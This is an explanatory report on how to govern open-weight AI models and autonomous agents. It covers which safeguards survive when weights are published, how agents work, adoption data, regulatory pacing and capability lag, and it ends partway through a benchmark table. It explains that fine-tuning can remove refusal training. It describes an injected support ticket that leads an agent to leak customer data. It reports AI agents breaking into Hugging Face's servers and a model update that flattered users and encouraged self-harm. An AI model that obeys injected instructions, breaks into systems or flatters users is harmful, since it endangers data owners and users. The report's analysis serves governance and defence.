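# Governing open-weight AI models and autonomous agents through testing and oversight

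## What open-weight models and autonomous agents are

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and change. An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A company can build agents on a model it keeps on its own servers, and a student can download an open-weight model just to summarise articles. But developers now publish open-weight models made for agent work, and anyone who downloads one can run an agent that no AI company supervises.

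### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces a response. Its developer runs it over a very large body of data and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs improve, rather than writing the rules for its responses by hand. The weights determine what the model produces from a given input. After training, they are stored in files that people can copy like any others. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

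The developer of a closed model keeps its weights. Users send requests to computers run by the developer or a partner and get responses back. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face, and users can run the model on their own machines. Frontier models, which can be open or closed, are those at or near the highest capability available at the time.

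Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of data, to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. With methods that train only a small number of parameters, this can take a few hours on one high-end graphics processor, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, though the largest models need far more. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, partly to make them refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that work with more fine-tuning.

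### Which safeguards survive publication

Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Developers train some of them into the model's weights, and others are part of the service around the model. Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write software that steals passwords. The model may refuse because of the safeguards in its weights. The service may also filter out the request before it reaches the model or filter out the response, and the company's staff may close the account if they notice a pattern in its history.

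In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, makes the same distinction between defences inside a model and defences that developers release alongside it, which users can easily switch off. The table shows what happens to the main safeguards once the weights are public.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the weights are public |
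|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | The weights | Remains, unless someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| Training the model to refuse | The weights | Travels with the download, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Filters on requests and responses | The host's software | Users can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account bans | The host's service | Cover only people who use that service |
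| Withdrawing or replacing the model | The host's service | Does not reach copies that people already have |

Two OpenAI models illustrate the last row. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Banning users also depends on the developer hosting the model. Anthropic could close the accounts of people who had used its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons development because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable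 to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

Safeguards inside the weights last longer than external filters, but they can still be removed. Casper and colleagues write that a person can undo them in any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make this laborious. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. External filters still have some use when developers publish them with the weights. The UK AI Security Institute recommends them against accidents and unskilled misuse, and as components that other companies can build into their products.

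### Open-weight and open-source

News reports often call these models "open source", a term from software. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. For most published AI models, the developer releases the weights but keeps the training data and training code, so users get the finished model without what they would need to recreate it.

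*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment backed by some 30 countries and international organisations, describes seven degrees of openness. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a particular application, as with the image generator Midjourney. At the third, other companies' software can send requests to the model through a programming interface (an API), as with Claude. At the fourth, customers can also fine-tune the model through the API, but the weights stay on the developer's machines. The fifth step matters most for control because it lets users download the weights, as with R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The sixth and seventh add the training data and code. The sixth limits how they can be used, as with the research model BLOOM, and the seventh sets no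 limits.

Governments have begun to settle names for the open end of this range. On 29 May 2026 the digital and technology ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved four labels, which bind nobody:

- "Weights Available" means that the weights and the code needed to run them are free to download, under a licence that restricts use.
- "Open Weights" means the same release under a true open-source licence.
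- "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, except for data that the developer cannot share for legal or technical reasons and must describe in detail instead.
- "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no such exception.

The Open Source Initiative (2026), a body that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, helped to draft the scheme.

When the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 3 model in December 2025 but not the data, Andreas Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused it of "open-washing". Liesenfeld argued that without documented data, outsiders cannot properly evaluate a model or check that it complies with the law. This is a fair complaint about scrutiny, but the missing data matters little for controlling how a model is used, because a person needs only the weights to run it and remove its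 safeguards.

### Hard cases for the definition

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Several recent releases do not fit this definition neatly.

Some open-weight models have restrictive licences. Under Kimi K3's terms, a business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Meta set a similar $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open. The G7's terminology classes both models as "Weights Available" rather than "Open Weights", but both are open-weight by the definition above. This wider definition is more useful for questions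 of safety because a licence can deter a large cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does not physically prevent a criminal from misusing the model. Licences may also be less binding than they appear. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield* (2026), Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation doubts that copyright covers weights at all, since a file of them is "basically data".

If somebody leaks a company's weights on a public site, the model meets the definition of open-weight even though the company never chose to release it, and anyone who has the files can use it without the company's filters or bans. If a thief keeps the weights private, the model remains closed because the public cannot download them. The thief can still do everything with it that a user can do with an open-weight model, without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain an ordinary developer. According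 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Many people also use open-weight models without downloading them. Google and Amazon both offer Muse Spark Open through their cloud services, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Customers who use it there are subject to any monitoring and bans the cloud company applies, but the model is still open-weight because its weights are public and customers can download them and leave. Mistral's Large 4 was a closed model for its first 23 days. The company opened it to users through its own interface on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

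### What makes an agent

A model on its own only turns inputs into outputs, so it cannot look up an order or move money. An agent is a model combined with software and tools that let the system choose and take a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives the model a list of available tools, carries out the actions named in its output, keeps a record of what has happened, and feeds the results back in. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) lists much the same parts: a language model, a record of earlier actions, tools such as database queries and email, longer-term memory and, in many cases, built-in checks.

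Suppose an online shop uses an agent for refunds, and a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken.

1. The scaffold gives the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools: search orders, read the refund policy, send an email, issue a refund.
2. The model's output names the order search. The scaffold runs the search and adds the result, a kettle delivered nine days ago, to the text that the model receives next.
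3. The model's next output calls for the refund policy. The policy allows refunds for 30 days and requires a photograph of damaged goods.
4. The message had no photograph, so the model writes an email to ask for one. The scaffold sends it and waits.
5. When the picture arrives, the model's output names the refund tool and the sum of £40. The scaffold checks this against a limit that the shop has set and passes the order to the payment system.
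6. The model writes a confirmation to the customer and marks the task as finished, and the loop ends.

Nobody at the shop wrote this sequence in advance. On another run the agent might read the policy first, or skip it. Kaptein and colleagues have seen agents take from a handful of steps to thousands, and follow different routes through the same task. They also show how ordinary steps can combine to cause harm. In one of their scenarios, a support ticket contains hidden instructions. The agent reads the ticket and then answers a question about an account, both of which are part of its job, and in doing so gives a customer's data to a stranger.

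Autonomy is a matter of degree, and the shop can adjust it without changing the model. The agent could only draft recommendations for an employee, issue refunds under £50 and ask about the rest, or handle every case and send the manager a weekly total. The more cautious arrangements, in which a person reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out, are commonly called "human in the loop". Autonomy also grows with the number of steps an agent takes between checks and with the range of tools it can use. An agent that can issue £40 refunds can do less harm than one that can write and run its own code.

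### Testing and oversight

The terms testing, evaluation, audit and oversight overlap in everyday use. Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and recording what happens. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or agent can do or tends to do. An audit is a formal review, internal or external, of whether a system or company meets set standards. Oversight is how people observe, approve, correct or stop an AI system and its developer.

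Evaluators of an agent have to decide exactly what they are evaluating, because the same model may do well with one scaffold and badly with another. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues therefore want evaluators to record the version of the system, its surroundings, the task and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities. A score for the shop's model alone would be weak evidence of whether its refund agent pays the right customers.

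Two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the public testing of advanced models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

### An agent on private machines

If the shop's agent relies on a closed model, the model's provider can watch the requests, block some of them and close the account. The provider can't do any of this if the shop downloads an open model's weights and runs the agent itself. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that Meta designed Muse Spark Open for long agent tasks and that the model can run on two high-end desktop Macs. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. Free scaffolds are also easy to find. According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and its offshoots have become the fastest-growing open-source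 projects in history.

An honest shopkeeper has good reasons to run an open-weight model on the shop's own computers. Customers' details stay there, and no supplier can retire or change the model. Running a model without a provider's filters can also help defenders. CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its work as an attack.

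A fraudster would have the same independence, and could change the refund agent's instructions so that it writes false claims to hundreds of shops, reads the replies and adjusts its story. No AI company would see the requests, have an account to close or be able to send an update to the machine. The shops, email services and payment companies involved would still see messages and transactions and could block them, but they could not switch off the agent.

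Cost and lack of skill still keep some people from using open-weight models. Mistral's examples for Large 4 all use eight graphics processors. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes money and expertise. They add that such a group can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download.

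## The argument that they speed up technological and institutional change

An agent that runs on private machines creates a problem of timing as well as one of supervision. If anyone can download a capable model a few months after the leading companies reach that level, and put it to work the same day, lawmakers have little time to learn what it does before people depend on it or misuse it. Several writers argued in 2025 and 2026 that the usual order of regulation, with the harm first and the rule afterwards, will not work here. Set out as premises, their argument is:

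1. Open release puts near-frontier ability in many hands within months, and nobody can withdraw it.
2. Agents turn that ability into finished work with little human labour, so people use it sooner and on a larger scale.
3. Legislatures, regulators and courts learn and make rules more slowly than this.

So rules that wait until people understand the harms will come too late, and governments and developers have to keep testing and overseeing the technology as it changes.

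### Who makes the argument

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but they do not take this as a sign of safety, and they warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They want developers to release models in tiers, with more openness for those that have proved safe.

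Clark points out in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy ideas assume governments can intervene through the services of a few companies. Releasing an open-weight model like Kimi K3 undoes that assumption. Clark expects the release to lead to a boom in new businesses, along with harms that nobody can yet identify. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with free ones.

Other versions of the argument focus on agents, whichever model they run on. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that when an agent causes harm, the legal system decides who is responsible slowly and after the fact, if at all. They are also promoting a remedy, a public registry that would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or company.

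In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report of November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

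### How quickly open-weight models spread

Kimi K3 is good evidence that open-weight models come close to the frontier. In July 2026, it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests, three points below the best closed American model (Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). Clark suspects that its developer, Moonshot, tuned it to do well on tests like these, somewhat weakening its broader skills. On hacking tasks, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

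The House investigation gives the most detailed picture of who uses such models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what the committees learned from questioning three American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. Its customers could learn this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

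DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. It counted any family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That threshold is low, since 25 families at the minimum come to $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. The committees call the three companies illustrative, and three cases are too few to show how common the practice is.

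Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models, cover far more users. The data count tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that open-weight models reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. New models often reached production scale within weeks of release and their use held up afterwards, which curiosity is unlikely to explain. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, puts the share at about 60% by autumn 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens in August 2026 on a similar service run by the software company Vercel.

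### What the usage figures miss

When a company runs a model on its own servers, its use does not appear in OpenRouter's data. Airbnb and DoorDash have also paid Chinese developers nothing, so their use would not appear in those developers' sales either. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the real use of Chinese models. Uren (2026) discusses this point in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*.

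But the same figures can also overstate it. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices and can easily change models, so the figures leave out people who use ChatGPT on their phones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, looked at broader measures and found that American models had 81% of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Most of the leading American models are closed.

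Tokens are also a poor measure of value. The 60% of tokens that Walker reports accounted for only 26% of spending on OpenRouter, because customers send routine work such as sorting and extracting text to cheap models and keep expensive ones for harder jobs. Trackers also report different shares. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November. UA.News relays a figure of 73% from another tracker less than two weeks later. Chinese developers are unlikely to have gained 20 points in that time, so the trackers probably count different sets of models.

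Download figures have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how much each model is used. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 open-weight language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total of a year earlier. About three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 280 times that number. Automated software tests also download small models repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it.

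*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that open-weight models made up 59.3% of the uses in research papers that used several families of models. Such papers often compare many models without relying on any one of them, so this share may not show how much researchers rely on open-weight models.

The first premise is therefore right about open-weight models in general but somewhat overstated for near-frontier ones. Most downloads are of small models. The OpenRouter data are better evidence about the largest models, and they show developers adopting capable new releases within weeks.

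### Copies, dependence and cost

Nobody can withdraw a model's files once they are released, but a company's dependence on the model is easier to undo. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivative models from Qwen alone, according to Just Security, and Alibaba could not recall them. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. A government may therefore still be able to get lawful companies to stop using a model years after its release, but it has no similar influence over someone who keeps a private copy for crime.

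Few people own a machine that can run the largest models, which limits how far these models can be "in many hands", but competition between hosts has largely removed that limit for ordinary users. Any company with servers can host a public model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* argues. Walker counts each model at each host as one endpoint, and the number of endpoints in use on OpenRouter rose from about 330 at the start of 2026 to 1,342 by autumn. The average price of a million tokens, across open and closed models, fell from $0.77 in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026.

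This answer works less well for the cases that worry governments most. A person who rents time on somebody else's servers is again under a host's supervision. To escape all supervision, the fraudster in the earlier example has to pay for hardware or settle for a smaller model. The cheapest way to use a large open-weight model is usually not the least supervised, but people who defend the first premise tend to count both advantages at once.

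### What agents add

Even when anyone can download a model, someone still has to do the work of applying it. The second premise is that agents reduce this work, and the clearest evidence is two large software projects in 2026.

Developers use Bun to run JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of the project from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could write or read carefully. The scale and speed are striking, even though Anthropic owns Bun and was therefore testing its own product under favorable conditions.

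In the second project, which took longer, GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line. The same engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. By that estimate, the calendar time fell by a factor of three to seven, and the labour fell by more.

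Rewrites suit agents unusually well. The old program already defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run both and compare the results, without having to find out what customers want. An agent asked to design a hospital's appointment system would have no such reference to check against. The two projects are strong evidence that agents can shorten a large, checkable job to days or months, but weaker evidence about work whose quality takes months to judge.

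They also do little to connect agents with open weights. Bun's rewrite used a closed model, as does much of the speed that people notice in 2026. The evidence for open models is more limited. Clark recounts Moonshot's report that Kimi K3, working alone for 48 hours, designed and checked a chip to run a very small AI model. This comes from the developer's own demonstrations, and nobody manufactured the chip as part of the run.

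On OpenRouter, software agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on 6 February 2026, according to Walker, and by late September they accounted for about 131 trillion tokens a week against 18 trillion from people. The ratio exaggerates how much more work agents do, because an agent sends the same long record of its task back to the model at every step. Still, a low price per token matters most for tasks with thousands of steps, and Walker lists agent steps among the jobs that customers have moved to open-weight models. Closed models seem to supply most of the new abilities, which open-weight models make cheap to use in bulk.

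Criminals can also use AI agents at scale. The House chairmen cite a series of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, over several days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source AI tool for testing computer defences, running on a model from DeepSeek. The reported attack combined a public model with public agent software, as the argument describes, but the case alone does not show how much the attacker would have achieved with older tools.

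### What slows adoption

The best-known case against the second premise is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the slower process in which people adopt the products and organisations adapt to them. They argue that a jump in methods does not bring an equal jump in adoption and organisational change. They compare AI to the electric motor. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to do so most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and airlines need evidence of safety before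 they hand over a task.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They credited AI with saving them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. Yet about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. AI had sped up the early stages of research, and work was piling up at later stages such as testing and checking. An experiment that requires growing cells, for example, takes just as long when a model proposed it. These are the scientists' own estimates, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, but the backlog suggests that producing ideas faster does not necessarily lead to faster discoveries.

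This limits the argument's premise to certain fields. Airbnb and DoorDash adopted open-weight models quickly because they could add one to a service that already ran on software. The same is true of start-ups. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network, and nearly half of those who replied used open-weight models to power their products. Drug companies have no similar way to shorten their clinical trials.

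The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also mainly slow people who follow rules. A bank has to satisfy its lawyers, security staff and regulator before it uses an agent, but a thief can use one against the bank without anyone's approval and loses little if nine attempts in ten fail. Slow adoption by organisations could therefore make matters worse, because the defenders are among the slow adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defences where attacks land, such as email systems and software with known flaws, and point out that defenders can use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. This is sound advice whether or not they are right about the overall pace, but it works only if defenders act in time, which depends on how quickly their institutions move.

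### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

People who say that law lags behind technology usually draw on one of two older ideas, which explain the lag differently.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave the standard account of the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Marchant saw two causes. Lawmakers write many statutes as if society and technology will not change, so the statutes become outdated as soon as the technology changes. The legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have also been getting slower. On this account, the problem lies in how laws are made and updated, so improving those processes would help. For instance, laws could expire unless legislators renew them, which would force a regular review.

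The British scholar David Collingridge described a deeper difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become expensive and slow because so much else depends on the technology. Lead in petrol was one of Collingridge's cases. Once manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around the additive, removing it meant changing those too. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would still face this dilemma, since it would not know which law to pass. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and decisions that people can correct later at low cost, rather than trying to forecast better.

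Control over lead in petrol weakened over decades as dependence on it grew, but the developer of an open-weight model loses control over the files on the day of publication, when knowledge of the harms is near its lowest. By Collingridge's standard, publishing weights is a poor decision to make in ignorance because nobody can reverse it. A test carried out before publication is therefore more useful than the same test a month later.

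The Huawei story fits neither idea well, although the House chairmen rely on it. Congress was warned in 2012, when the equipment was not yet everywhere, so ignorance was not the obstacle. Earlier evidence would not have helped, because the carriers had a good product at a low price and for years nobody with power was willing to pay for the alternative.

### Model generations beside rules

To help readers judge the third premise, the table compares the time between the releases of three successive Moonshot models with the time three rules took to go from public proposal to application.

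| Event | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.5 | July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3 | January 2026 | July 2026 | 6 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | 2026 | December 2026 | Under 12 months |
| US licence rule on remote use of AI chips | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 3 days |

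At Moonshot's pace, a developer could release 13 generations of models between the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act and the date when its duties for high-risk systems apply. The Commission wrote its draft before ChatGPT existed. But part of the delay was a choice, since the EU passed an amending law that pushed the date back from August 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

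The same law included the ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include it. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU added the ban during negotiations in 2026, and it applied before the end of that year. EU lawmakers therefore acted more than six times as fast on a narrow harm that people could see and few would defend.

The American rule requires licences for certain advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department announced it as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. Mint reports the announcement, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) gives the starting date. The three-day figure understates how long the rule took, since officials must have spent some time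 drafting it in private.

A comparison like this can mislead readers who assume that each new model makes existing rules obsolete. The ban on nudification apps targets a use, so it applies to images made with new models as well as old ones. Rules become outdated faster when they depend on a technical detail, such as the amount of computing power used in training. The table is better evidence that broad legislation is slow than that all law is out of date.

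### When governments move fast

Other examples confirm that governments can act quickly. According to Lawfare, the annual US defence bill of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Mint reports that an order that became public in October 2026 banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. The June 2026 export controls that made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models were even faster.

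In each case the government was ordering its own staff or a company it could name and find. None of these measures changed what a private person could do with a downloaded file. The 30-day deadline also came 11 months after DeepSeek's R1 model had made the company famous, so the 30 days covered only carrying out a decision that had taken most of a year to make. And orders do not always reach every office. In September 2026 a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

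In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and on 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation over this and other alleged attacks, as Blycha and colleagues note. The lawsuit came quickly, four months after the incident, but a judgment that establishes what the law requires of other developers could take years.

Institutions, then, are slow to make general rules but much faster with bans, orders and lawsuits against particular targets. Targeted action may be enough for closed models, since the target is an identifiable company. Open-weight models are harder to govern because the people who would have to obey are numerous and mostly unknown.

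### Whether continual testing follows

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need another step. Testing addresses the ignorance in Collingridge's dilemma by revealing what a model can do before it harms people, but it gives nobody additional control over the model. If a government learns in October that a model published in September can break into banks, it can warn the banks but cannot stop the model from circulating.

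The House chairmen describe a similar case. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Its ability was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The restriction on Mythos Preview had given defenders some time, and they learned from the test of Zhipu's model that this time had run out. The restriction and the test were both useful, and neither required a new law.

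Critics of new rules draw a different conclusion from lawmakers' slowness. The Atlantic Council's article urges regulators to police conduct rather than code. Fraud, extortion and breaking into computers are already crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, so prosecutors need not wait for a statute about open-weight models. This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that existing law doesn't apply. But prosecutors need a culprit, and Blycha and colleagues argue that courts and investigators, with their present methods, will struggle to trace an agent's actions to the person responsible. Prosecution also comes after the damage, which is tolerable for a stolen £40 refund but much less so for an attack on a hospital.

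Another advantage of testing is that it can start before anyone knows what the law should require. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that companies first submit models to a standards body voluntarily, and that this become a legal duty once the tests have proved reliable. Collingridge would probably have approved of this order, because it allows a bad test to be corrected before it is written into law. The voluntary stage covers only developers who choose to take part, and a company that plans to publish its weights regardless may have little reason to join.

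### Which kinds of change are faster

People who claim that open-weight models and agents "accelerate change" often don't distinguish between faster invention, faster adoption and faster institutional change. The evidence is strongest for faster adoption. Within about a year, open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from roughly a third to well over half, and agents went from a minority of the traffic to most of it. These figures reflect adoption by software developers and online businesses, and schools and courts may not move as quickly.

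Whether open weights speed up invention is harder to assess. Developers launched 362 models on OpenRouter in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, but many were minor. Public weights do help people build new things, such as Composer 2. However, the House chairmen cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect the outputs of American closed models and reproduce their abilities. To the extent that this is right, publishing the weights spreads existing inventions faster without speeding up invention itself. It may even slow later inventions if the companies that pay for the research earn less from it.

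The evidence for faster institutional change is the weakest, and the claim seems to conflict with the third premise, which says that institutions are slow. Both can be true if "change" means that institutions come under pressure sooner and react more often. The Trump administration's idea of making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which The Straits Times describes, is one such reaction. There are few signs that institutions are changing how they work. Airbnb and DoorDash put new models into services they already ran, and Congress looked into Chinese AI with letters, briefings and a 50-page report, much as it had looked into Huawei in 2012.

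## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

How soon institutions come under this pressure depends partly on capability lag, the time between a closed model first reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, published estimates of the lag range from about two to about eight months. The estimates differ mostly because testers measured different things and ran their tests differently.

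All of these estimates are backward-looking. Testers find the closed model closest in performance to a new open-weight model and count the months between the two release dates. Nobody can yet measure how long open-weight developers will take to match today's best closed model.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks vary in difficulty, and testers rarely run every model on all of them, so a plain average of scores can mislead. CAISI gets round this with item response theory, which examiners use to estimate, from the same answer sheets, how able each student is and how hard each question is. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as the students and individual tasks as the questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

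σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results. It gives each model a single ability estimate, θ, and so assumes that one number can represent a model's skill at both mathematics and hacking.

CAISI weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. A benchmark that is the only one in its domain therefore counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined.

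The published scores put θ on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model's odds of solving a task are its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. An extra 200 points roughly triples those odds, and an extra 400 multiplies them by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, a 460-point difference that multiplies the odds by about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. If V4 solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 solves a task nine times in ten, GPT-5.5 would reach 99%, and a short test might not show any difference between them.

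CAISI converts points into months by plotting the scores of models that set a new record for their country against their release dates, then fitting one straight line for the United States and another for China, as it explains in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In the May evaluation, the Chinese line was about eight months behind the American one. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. This method measures the lag between two countries, so it can stand in for the lag between open and closed models only while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

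### One model, several lags

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. CAISI estimated a gap six months longer, and its results show where the difference came from.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
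| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
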